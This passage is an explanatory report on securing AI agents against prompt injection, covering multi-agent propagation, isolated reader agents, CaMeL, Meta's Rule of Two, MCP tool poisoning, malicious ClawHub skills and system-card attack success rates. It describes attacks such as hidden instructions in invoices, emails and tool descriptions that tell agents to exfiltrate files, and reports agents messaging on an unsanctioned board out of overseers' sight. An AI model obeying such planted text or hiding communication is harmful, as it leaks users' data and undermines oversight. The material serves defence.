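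The lead also still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of cases after a correction from a model in its own family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. A developer who wants a second opinion should probably use a different company's model and have it read the original document instead of another agent's summary.

The lead's choices also depended on labels. When the researchers reversed the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the lead's own model family, the lead obtained the risky answer in 74.6% of tasks instead of 25.9%. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's example runs. In a later test with Minimax-M3, hiding the labels improved most safety measures. Proof that the labels were genuine confirmed which model wrote an answer but not whether the answer was safe, and it made the harm score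 worse in all three harnesses.

These results have some limits. The researchers put the risky goal directly into the sub-agent's instructions, so they measured what happens after an agent is compromised, not how often a poisoned document would compromise it. Another language model scored the runs, although its scores agreed fairly well with experts' scores on a sample of 96.

### Why a person cannot check every output

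A person can watch one agent and interrupt it when it goes off course, but Anthropic expects this to work less well with several agents. If eight agents work in parallel and each finishes a step every 30 seconds, a supervisor reading every result would have less than four seconds for each. Adding supervisors would give each one less to read, but each would then see only part of the work.

Even a careful reader could miss harm that comes from several outputs combined. One worker might write a script that collects error logs, some of which contain customers' names. Another might set up a nightly upload of the reports folder to a public website, and a third might tidy the project by saving the logs in that folder. Each change looks reasonable on its own, but together they publish the customers' names.

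It is more practical to review the combined result before the system does something it can't undo. In TrustFork, when a lead agent that had heard from all four sub-agents corrected a risky decision before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. The lead made these corrections, not a person, but a warning would also be of little use to a human reviewer if it arrived after files had been deleted.

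It is also difficult to work out afterwards what happened. Li and colleagues point out that a decision may pass through several agents, files and retries, so no single agent's record explains it. The record may also omit some communication. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during the July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

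### Isolating untrusted text in a sub-agent

Dividing the work can also make a system safer. If a sub-agent has no tools and can return only a few specific facts, it can read hostile text without giving the attacker much influence over the rest of the system.

Suppose a company uses agents to process invoices that arrive by email. For each invoice, the harness starts a new reader agent with no tools, no credentials and no memory of earlier invoices. The reader must return a supplier number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary code checks that the supplier is on the company's list, that the amount is a number below a set limit and that the date is valid. The lead agent receives only these three values, not the invoice itself.

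An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger. The reader agent may try to obey, but it can't send email, and the instruction doesn't fit into a field for a number or a date. A field that allows only eight values can carry at most three bits, too little for a sentence. Starting a new reader agent for each invoice also prevents one hostile invoice from affecting how the system reads the next.

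The fixed-program browsing agents described earlier use the same kind of reader. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL also tracks which values came from untrusted text and prevents them from influencing privileged operations. The protection depends on limits on what the reader can do and checks on its output, so it works even if the reader treats everything in the document as true.

This defense stops working if the reader can return free text. A developer might add a "notes" field to pass unusual payment terms to the lead. That field could then contain a sentence like the one about the access codes, and the lead might trust it because it came from another agent. The database agent in *OMNI-LEAK* had this weakness, and it could also query private data. Putting an agent in a separate context provides little isolation if the agent keeps its tools and can send any text to the lead.

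Like a fixed program, the method doesn't suit open-ended requests, such as doing whatever a client asks for by email, because the lead agent needs the email's contents.

Finally, a value can have the right format and still be false. An attacker could send an invoice with a real supplier's number and an inflated amount, and it would pass every check in the example. The lead may trust the amount more because it arrived in a validated form. To catch this, the company has to compare the amount with its own purchase order, and take the supplier's bank details from its own records instead of the invoice.

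## What must developers secure when they build an agent from a kit?

The checks on those invoice fields are ordinary code that somebody has to write. In a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, the maker writes most of this code. A company that builds its own agent from a software development kit has to write much of it itself.

### What the kit leaves to the developer

A kit supplies the harness, and the developer adds the tools and the instructions. Suppose a furniture shop builds a support agent that answers questions about products, looks up orders and files returns. The kit can run a function called "file return", but it contains no rules about who may return which order.

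The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, outside services and users. It assigns sandboxing, least-privilege access, monitoring, input and output checks and audit logs to deployers. The furniture shop is a deployer, so it has work to do even where the kit provides a suitable feature:

| | What a kit typically offers | What the shop still has to do |
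|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A list of allowed tools and a way to stop a call before it runs | Decide, for example, that the agent may file a return but not issue a large refund |
| Isolation | Support for running code in a container | Choose the container and limit its files and network access |
| Credentials | A way to give a tool a key | Issue a key that covers only orders, and keep it out of the model's input |
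| Logging | A record of model and tool calls | Decide who reads the record and which customer details it may contain |
| Separation between customers | A session or user identifier | Verify who the customer is, and block access to other people's orders |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If the model fills in the customer number when it looks up an order, a customer can ask it to use someone else's. That request fails, whatever the model writes, if the shop's own code takes the number from the customer's login. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar shop and recommends either asking for the customer's credentials before such an action or limiting the whole session to that customer's data. Each customer's memory also needs to be kept separate, because a shared notes file could carry one customer's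 address, or a hostile instruction, into another customer's conversation.

A builder can restrict an agent's access more easily than the maker of a general assistant can. Anthropic points out in its letter to NIST that a developer can give an agent built for a single workflow a narrow set of tools, and can narrow each tool as well. An agent that makes payments, for example, doesn't need the ability to pay every possible recipient. The furniture shop knows its agent's tasks in advance, so least privilege is much easier to apply than for an agent that learns its task from a conversation.

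The kits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2025 differ in what they give the developer to start with. The Claude Agent SDK uses the same harness as Claude Code, so an agent can come with tools for editing files and running commands. The developer restricts these tools with permission rules or an approval function, and normally has to supply the container. OpenAI's Agents SDK is built around functions that the developer writes, which run inside the developer's own program unless they are moved elsewhere. By default, the SDK records each run and sends the record to OpenAI, which helps with investigations but can put customers' details in another company's logs.

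Google's Agent Development Kit distinguishes between tools that act with the agent's own identity and tools that act with the user's. It stores sessions under a user identifier, but the application has to verify that the identifier belongs to the person typing. One of its options for running generated code has "unsafe" in its name because it runs the code without isolation. Kits change quickly, so a developer should check these points in the installed version.

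### Safeguards that stay behind in the product

A chat product usually adds its own instructions and safeguards to the model. A developer who has tried the model there may therefore be wrong to expect the same behaviour through the programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model directly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much a system prompt can matter. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, such as illegal drugs and violent extremism. Through the API, 96.34% of responses were harmless with no system prompt, compared with 98.54% with a near-final version of claude.ai's system prompt. Harmful responses were about two and a half times as common without the prompt.

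The differences were larger in long conversations with a simulated user. In those about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 69% of conversations through the API and 90% on claude.ai. In those about child safety, the figures were 86% and 99%. The prompt also made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often, 0.47% of the time instead of 0.09%.

The system prompt may not explain the whole gap, because the model always reasoned before answering on claude.ai, while the API figures combine runs with and without reasoning. Neither set of tests included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic uses in production.

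The comparison also doesn't measure prompt injection. It tests whether the model declines harmful requests from the user, whereas in an indirect injection the user's request is harmless and the hostile text comes from elsewhere. A prompt that makes Claude more careful with questions about drugs may do nothing to stop it from following a hidden instruction in a customer's attachment. The results show only that developers can't assume the model alone will behave as the product does. Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors or people with bad intentions.

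The same applies to controls outside the model. OpenAI's link check and Anthropic's site blocking in Claude for Chrome are features of particular products. If a developer writes a simple function that fetches web pages, the model can use it to open any address, including one that contains a customer's data.

### How model output can trigger a software flaw

Agent frameworks contain ordinary bugs, and some of these bugs become more dangerous because the model's output can reach them. A programmer may treat that output as internal to the system, even though a stranger's email can influence it.

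LangChain, a widely used open-source framework, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-68664. The framework can save its objects, such as messages, as structured text and rebuild them later. It marks text that represents its own objects with a special key. The functions that saved data didn't neutralise this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so data with the right structure became a LangChain object when the program loaded it.

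An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model put such a structure in the extra fields of its reply. Some common operations, such as streaming a response, saved and reloaded those fields automatically. The loading function could then create objects the developer never intended, or read secrets from the program's environment, where developers often keep their keys. LangChain fixed the flaw in December 2025 and stopped loading secrets from the environment by default.

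In 2026, Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-26030 in the Python version of Semantic Kernel, its kit for building agents. The flaw was in the search filter of an in-memory data store and could let an attacker run code. If a developer lets the model fill in the search terms, text the agent has read can influence the filter.

Both flaws resemble SQL injection and, like it, can be fixed completely, because a program can keep data separate from code even though a model can't. Developers can install the fixes and treat everything the model writes as untrusted input. A sandbox and limited credentials reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

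### Meta's Rule of Two

A builder can also choose a design in which a successful injection achieves little. The simplest guide is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
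- It changes things or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only communication. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete private files breaks Meta's rule even if it can't send anything. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and can access the user's private details, so it needs the user's confirmation before booking anything, and it can't open web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant reads websites and fills in forms, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change a company's production systems, so it receives data only from authors the company trusts.

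The coding agent shows how hard the rule is to follow in practice. Programmers use packages and documentation from strangers, so the company has to filter these out or have someone review them. An agent can get around this by changing its properties during a session. It can search the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. However, any hostile text it found online stays in its context and could still distort its answer. Meta says the rule doesn't cover such less serious results of injection, or mistakes the agent makes without an attacker.

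### Six patterns for narrower agents

The Rule of Two limits what an agent can access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and describe six patterns for arranging the agent's parts. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some generality.

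| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Word a request so that the model chooses the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Falsify the value for the attacker's own document |
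| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text and returns values the planner can't see | Falsify one of those values, such as an address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

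The invoice reader and the browsing agents with fixed programs described earlier are versions of these patterns. For the furniture shop, an action-selector might be enough for most requests. The model matches a question such as "where's my sofa?" to a fixed action that retrieves the customer's last order. But the agent can't help with requests the shop didn't anticipate.

A design pattern gives little protection if the individual tools are too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that organises a user's files and commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Both commands suit the task, but a hostile file could still get the assistant to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. A safer design would have a separate model read each file and return only a category, then let ordinary code decide where the file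 goes.

The patterns also suit some jobs better than others. The researchers apply them to ten kinds of application. For an email and calendar assistant, they expect planning in advance to work for most requests, because the choice of actions rarely needs to depend on a message's content. For a software engineering agent, they list only the dual LLM pattern.

### One email, step by step through CaMeL

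Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Its planning model never sees hostile text but may still act on a value that came from it, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes this weakness.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the third-quarter figures to the company's accountant, using the address in the latest email about the audit. An attacker has just sent the user an email about the audit that gives the attacker's address as the accountant's and contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward the whole inbox.

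The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python with four steps:

1. Find the latest email about the audit and store it as *message*.
2. Ask a second model, which has no tools, for the accountant's address in *message*, and store the answer as *address*.
3. Open the file of figures and store it as *figures*.
4. Send *figures* to *address*.

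CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The second model reads the attacker's email, but the hidden line has no effect because the program has no step for forwarding the inbox. The false address still gets through, because the second model is supposed to find an address. With only the dual LLM pattern, the assistant would send the figures to the attacker.

CaMeL also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values keeps a record of their origins. In this example, the tags might look like this:

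| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| *message* | An email from outside the company | The user and the sender |
| *address* | The same email, through the second model | The user and the sender |
| *figures* | The company's drive | The user, the finance director and the accountant |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. The email policy here requires every recipient to have permission to read everything in the message. The attacker isn't among the permitted readers of *figures*, so the interpreter blocks the email. The policy doesn't have to detect that the attacker's email was hostile. If the second model had found the accountant's real address, the interpreter would have allowed the email.

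A developer could instead use a policy that checks where the address came from. The interpreter would then send mail to known contacts automatically but ask the user before using an address that came from an outside email. This would also catch a false address when the outgoing message contains nothing private, but it would interrupt the user more often.

The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the second model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that provides the planning model then sees the request but not the emails.

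### How many tasks CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing about as well as an undefended agent on ordinary tasks, but newer measurements suggest that it performs considerably worse.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialist agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

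The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the loss came from having to plan without seeing the data. Policies like the one in the email example could block more tasks. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add this to every tool description, as the builder of a real system would.

A test by the developers of a competing defence gave a much worse result. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may have affected CaMeL's score. The comparison is also between two defences, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would have completed without CaMeL.

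FIDES, a related design that tracks how sensitive and trustworthy information is, lost less performance. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), it scored 6.3% below a basic agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model, again with policy checks turned off. This result and the one from Peters-Gill and colleagues both suggest that the performance loss shrinks as models get better at planning.

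The benefit is harder to measure with the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks per model in a second benchmark. CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. The researchers warn that these attacks were not adaptive, and that large-scale adaptive testing has succeeded against every frontier model tested.

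An adaptive test, *AutoDojo* (2026), gives better evidence for CaMeL. It rewrites its injections to get past whichever defence it is testing. The most robust defences were CaMeL and another system, ROPE. Both restrict where a tool's inputs may come from, and rewording an email doesn't change its source.

### Later versions

The original CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The lead agent's program put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the attacker.

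The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The lead agent can write "send the provided content to the recipient", but it passes the summary as a value that the other agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. Multi-CaMeL stopped all the attacks in the benchmark, but it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points with the two strongest models.

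CaMeL may also discover a forbidden step only after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running any of it. Suppose a company requires agents to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeLoT translates the agent's program into a model of every path it could take. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, it reports that path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval step. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified treatment of loops may reject some safe programs. Checks that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still have to wait until the program runs.

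When a policy blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) automatically searches for another permitted way to continue. This could recover some tasks that strict rules would otherwise stop.

### What CaMeL cannot prevent

Like the invoice reader, CaMeL doesn't check whether information is true, so an attacker who can alter the file of figures can still get false numbers sent to the real accountant. A hidden instruction could also change the wording of an email the program was already going to send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such an email could carry secrets in invisible characters if it goes to the attacker. A policy on readers would block this only if the secrets were tagged correctly.

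As with the fixed browsing programs, an attacker can also influence which existing path the program takes. Researchers call this branch steering. It matters more for agents that operate a screen, because their programs contain many branches that depend on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds a second check of what the model reports seeing. If that check detects an attack, the program stops.

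Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, and Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do it. A builder can do it more easily, since the furniture shop can write rules for a handful of tools once and test them. But rules that are too strict cause frequent approval requests, and rules that are too loose let the attacker's email through.

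Finally, CaMeL trusts the user's request. If an attacker persuades an employee to paste in a hostile prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the planning model will write a program that carries it out. The policies still prevent the program from sending the figures to a forbidden reader, but it can do anything the employee's policies allow.

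## What risks come with third-party tools, plugins and skills?

The furniture shop wrote its own tools for looking up orders and filing returns. But according to Anthropic, agents get most of their real-world capability from tools that run on other companies' infrastructure. The supplier of such a tool can influence both the software that runs and the text the model reads.

### How a tool enters an agent

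Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed and donated to the Linux Foundation in late 2025. The supplier provides an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. A local server runs on the user's machine, and a remote server runs on its operator's.

Suppose a user adds a weather server. The harness requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, such as a city. The harness adds this to the model's input so that the model can determine when and how to use each tool. When the user asks about the weather in Oslo, the model requests a forecast, the server runs its code, and the harness adds the result to the model's input.

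A dishonest supplier can therefore attack in two ways. Its code can steal files from the machine it runs on, and text in a tool's description or results can get the model to steal them with its other tools. Reviewing the code, as one would for a software package, helps only against the first attack, because a reviewer of the weather server's code can't tell what text the server will return later.

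Skills and plugins carry the same two risks. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts. The model loads the instructions when a task seems to need them, and the agent is supposed to follow them, like those in a project's rules file. A plugin bundles connectors, skills, commands and sub-agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority. A malicious skill can use the agent's files, shell and logged-in sessions without exploiting a software flaw.

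### Poisoned tool descriptions

In a tool poisoning attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. For example, the description of a weather tool might tell the agent to send the project's password file to a certain address for "compliance logging" before it answers. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that this text enters the model's input when the harness registers the tool. The attack can therefore work even if the user never asks about the weather, and the model may carry out the theft using only legitimate tools from other suppliers.

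In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether the frameworks that developers use to build agents offer any protection. They connected each agent to two servers, an honest one with tools for files and web requests and a hostile one. They then planted a secret in a shared folder and gave the agent a harmless task. The tests covered 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which used the tool's description. They ran the tests in eleven frameworks, including LangChain, Semantic Kernel and Google's Agent Development Kit, and through OpenAI's API without a framework.

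None of the frameworks checked a description before passing it to the model. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the scored runs, and the rate depended much more on the model than on the framework. It ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve setups had overall rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, largely because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name.

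The 22.9% mostly measures how often a model followed the injected instructions, rather than how often data leaked. The secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. In about half of the successful attacks, the model passed the attacker's address to one of the hostile server's own tools, which only recorded the call, though a real attacker's tool might have done more. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the injection in four of its ten failures but still carried it out.

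*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. In their own tests for the paper, Shaikh and Montaruli found no such general pattern. The three newest Claude models they tested failed less than 2% of the time, while the two older ones failed more than 12% of the time. But Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor.

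The researchers made five disclosures of their findings to four vendors, who rejected all five. The security policy of one framework, Haystack, makes the application's developer responsible for checking outside input. So the kits' makers may not regard this as a flaw, but a builder who assumes that the kit checks descriptions is protected only by the model. A simple scanner for suspicious patterns would help only partly. The scanner Shaikh and Montaruli tried rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but also nine of 125 harmless descriptions.

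The same study also cites 14 conventional flaws that the company OX Security identified in MCP software. One lets attackers run their own code through the channel that connects local servers.

### Local tools and remote tools

A developer who installs a local tool can read its code and keep using the same version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the user has approved it. Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull". *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no way to lock a tool's description to one version, so a server that passed an audit may later behave differently.

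For example, a company might approve a remote translation tool in March. In June, a new owner could change the tool's description to ask for every file in the folder "for context". The agent would receive the new description. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's current description with the previous one.

One advantage of remote tools is that their code runs on the operator's server, so it can't read the user's disk directly and receives only what the agent sends. A local tool server may have all the access the user has. Anthropic first ran Cowork's local servers inside the product's virtual machine, but moved them out because they were hard to audit there, they could break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs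 and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

A local tool can behave differently even when its version is fixed, because the program may download new commands each time it runs and the information it fetches can always change. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README into the model's input. The email attacks on chat assistants also came through legitimate connections.

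Anthropic therefore recommends checking a tool's results as strictly as web pages if the tool uses the network. A small, fast model can do this before the main model sees the results. The check causes some delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs later, where a theft looks like any other authorised request.

### What the ClawHub audit counted

ClawHub is the public skills marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. On 1 February, the security company Koi disclosed that it had audited all 2,857 skills then available and classed 341 of them, or 12%, as malicious (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026).

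All 341 led to malware or stole credentials, so the count doesn't include skills that were merely careless:

- 335 came from what appeared to be a single campaign. Their documentation claimed that the user first had to install another program, which was malware for stealing passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.
- Three used a similar trick with a fake authentication tool.
- Two offered a working search of a betting market but contained a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine.
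- One posed as a weather tool and sent the credentials in the agent's settings file to an outside address.

Nearly all of these skills relied on deceiving a person, and Koi describes users following the installation steps by hand. Even a model that resisted every injection wouldn't have protected someone who pasted the command into a terminal. An agent with a shell could also follow the steps, and *SoK* (2026) reports that some of the skills' documentation got agents to run malicious commands. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, concludes that most were ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

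The later figure of 1,184 comes from a separate report, *ClawHavoc*, and is not an update of Koi's count. The report is by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company. Antiy counted malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository up to 5 February, including many that the marketplace had already removed. It traced them to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them. Koi's count had risen to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills.

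Other audits reached very different totals. *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 31 May, ClawHub's automated review classed only 206 of 67,453 skills, or 0.3%, as malicious. The audits used different methods, and ClawHub had been removing malicious skills since February, so the lower figure doesn't show that attackers had lost interest. One campaign can also upload hundreds of near-identical skills, so the share of malicious skills is a poor measure of how likely a user is to install one.

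### How much does a reviewed directory help?

After Koi's disclosure, ClawHub began hiding any skill that three users had reported, and it later added automatic scanning. Data from Koc and colleagues, who compared three scanners, show how hard such scanning is. VirusTotal combines many antivirus engines, a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests.

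Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged 14. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious, many of which had broad access or didn't disclose what they did. The scanners seem to detect different risks, with antivirus engines finding harmful code and SkillSpector finding questionable instructions. All the scanners missed 50 of the malicious skills, which the review identified from other evidence, such as who had published them.

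A language model made the final classifications behind these results, so they may be wrong, and the researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA. But *MalSkills* (2026) gives independent evidence that scanning misses malicious skills. It reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries, including ClawHub, that claim to run security checks.

Anthropic calls curation the main defence against compromised tools today. It maintains a directory of reviewed connectors but lets users add others, because it doesn't want a few gatekeepers to control which tools agents can use. Ongoing review can catch changes to a remote tool that a single inspection would miss, though a harmful change may do damage before the next review. Reviewing a connector also can't ensure that every document it delivers will be safe.

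### Pinning, permissions and trials on fake data

Pinning, or staying on a version that someone has checked, prevents a harmful update from arriving automatically but also delays security fixes. For a remote tool, a developer can save a copy of the approved description and disable the tool if the description changes. This check wouldn't detect a change in the operator's code or in the tool's results.

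Permissions limit what a tool can do even if it is malicious, but they have to cover the whole set of tools. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, poisoned descriptions made the agent use the legitimate server's file and web tools, so restricting only the malicious tool wouldn't have stopped the theft.

The harness also shouldn't rely on a supplier's description of how dangerous its tool is. MCP lets suppliers label actions as destructive, which can prompt an agent to ask before taking them, but a hostile supplier can write a false label. In the same study, attacks through such labels succeeded in 24.3% of runs.

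Anthropic recommends testing anything from outside its directory with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage. A tester might set up a mailbox of invented messages and some fake keys, then watch what the tool reads and where it sends data. On a test machine with no real credentials, this could have exposed ClawHub's fake weather tool. Testing is less useful against a tool that waits for a particular request before it misbehaves, or a remote tool whose operator behaves well until the customer connects real accounts.

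### Who chooses the tools?

Which of these controls are practical depends on who chooses the tools. Users of a code-running assistant usually pick from the provider's directory, although they or their employer may add other connectors. Users of a local coding agent can install almost anything, and a shared configuration file may add a server they didn't choose. The builder of an SDK-built agent chooses the tools for all its customers, who may never see the list.

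| Control | Code-running assistant | Local coding agent | SDK-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed directory | The provider maintains one, and an employer can require it | Available, but the developer can easily install tools from elsewhere | The builder can keep a short list of approved tools |
| Version pinning | Not possible for remote connectors | Possible for local servers, skills and packages | Possible for tools that the builder hosts |
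| Per-tool permissions | Limited to the settings that the provider and the connected service offer | Permission rules, plus a container for local servers | The builder can enforce narrow limits in code |
| Trial on fake data | A separate account with invented content | A container or spare machine without real credentials | A test system before release |

SDK builders can make the fullest use of all four controls because they can test the tools before any customer uses them. But if they approve a bad tool, it reaches every customer at once.

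The same controls apply to each member of a multi-agent system. A poisoned tool connected to one member can affect the others through that member's reports, so the builder has to check even the least powerful agent's tools. Browsing agents can also use connectors, and they share the browser with extensions, which update automatically unless an administrator prevents it.

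## How much does one model's resistance to attack vary between kinds of agent?

Even when a company has vetted every tool its agent uses, the agent's security still depends partly on whether the model obeys hostile text. Most studies of this problem look at one kind of agent and choose their own models and attacks, so they can't show whether the same model is easier to attack in a browser than in a code editor.

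The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. They give attack success rates, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, for one model in several settings, which Anthropic calls surfaces. The coding surface corresponds to the local coding agent, and browser use to the browsing agent. In computer use, the model operates a graphical interface directly. Separate benchmarks cover tool use, which is closest to a chat assistant with connected accounts or an agent built from a kit. None of these tests covers a team of agents, and Naik and colleagues' experiments suggest that results for a single agent are a poor guide to how a team will perform.

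### How Anthropic runs the tests

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade uses search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advice from people to improve its attacks. It makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios.

The browser test changed during 2026. In February, an automated attacker wrote ten attacks for each of 389 scenarios. By May, almost none of the automated attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for new attacks on more complex websites. Anthropic built 129 scenarios from their work, with ten attempts at each. A program in each scenario checks whether the attack succeeded.

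The cards give two rates, the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and these can differ greatly. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds 20 times, all in one scenario, the first rate is 1% and the second is 10%.

Anthropic runs each test with and without its additional safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, which check a tool's results before the model acts on them. Some products also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack must get past both the probes and the classifier.

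The table shows results for three models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting. Each of the last two columns gives two figures, the first without safeguards and the second with them.

| Model | Surface | Attacker | Scenarios and attempts at each | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | Shade, earlier version | 40 × 200 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
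| | Computer use | Shade, strengthened | 14 × 200 | 17.8% → 9.7% | 78.6% → 57.1% |
| | Browser | Automated | 389 × 10 | 0.29% → 0.08% | 2.06% → 0.77% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding | Shade, strengthened | 40 × 200 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 57.5% → 37.5% |
| | Computer use | Shade, strengthened | 14 × 200 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 129 × 10 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 62.8% → 3.9% |
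| Opus 5 (July) | Coding | Shade, strengthened | 40 × 200 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 32.5% → 10.0% |
| | Computer use | Shade, strengthened | 14 × 200 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 7.1% → 7.1% |
| | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 129 × 10 | 3.70% → 0% | 8.5% → 0% |

Anthropic did not state the number of coding and computer-use scenarios in February, but the percentages are consistent with the 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios in the later cards. The February browser figures with safeguards come from runs without extended thinking, and the July ones are for auto mode.

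In one row, Shade broke more of the computer-use scenarios for Opus 4.8 with safeguards (57.1%) than without them (50.0%). The difference comes from one scenario, in which Shade failed all 200 attempts without safeguards and succeeded once in 200 attempts with them. With only 14 scenarios, a single lucky attempt can move the rate by seven percentage points.

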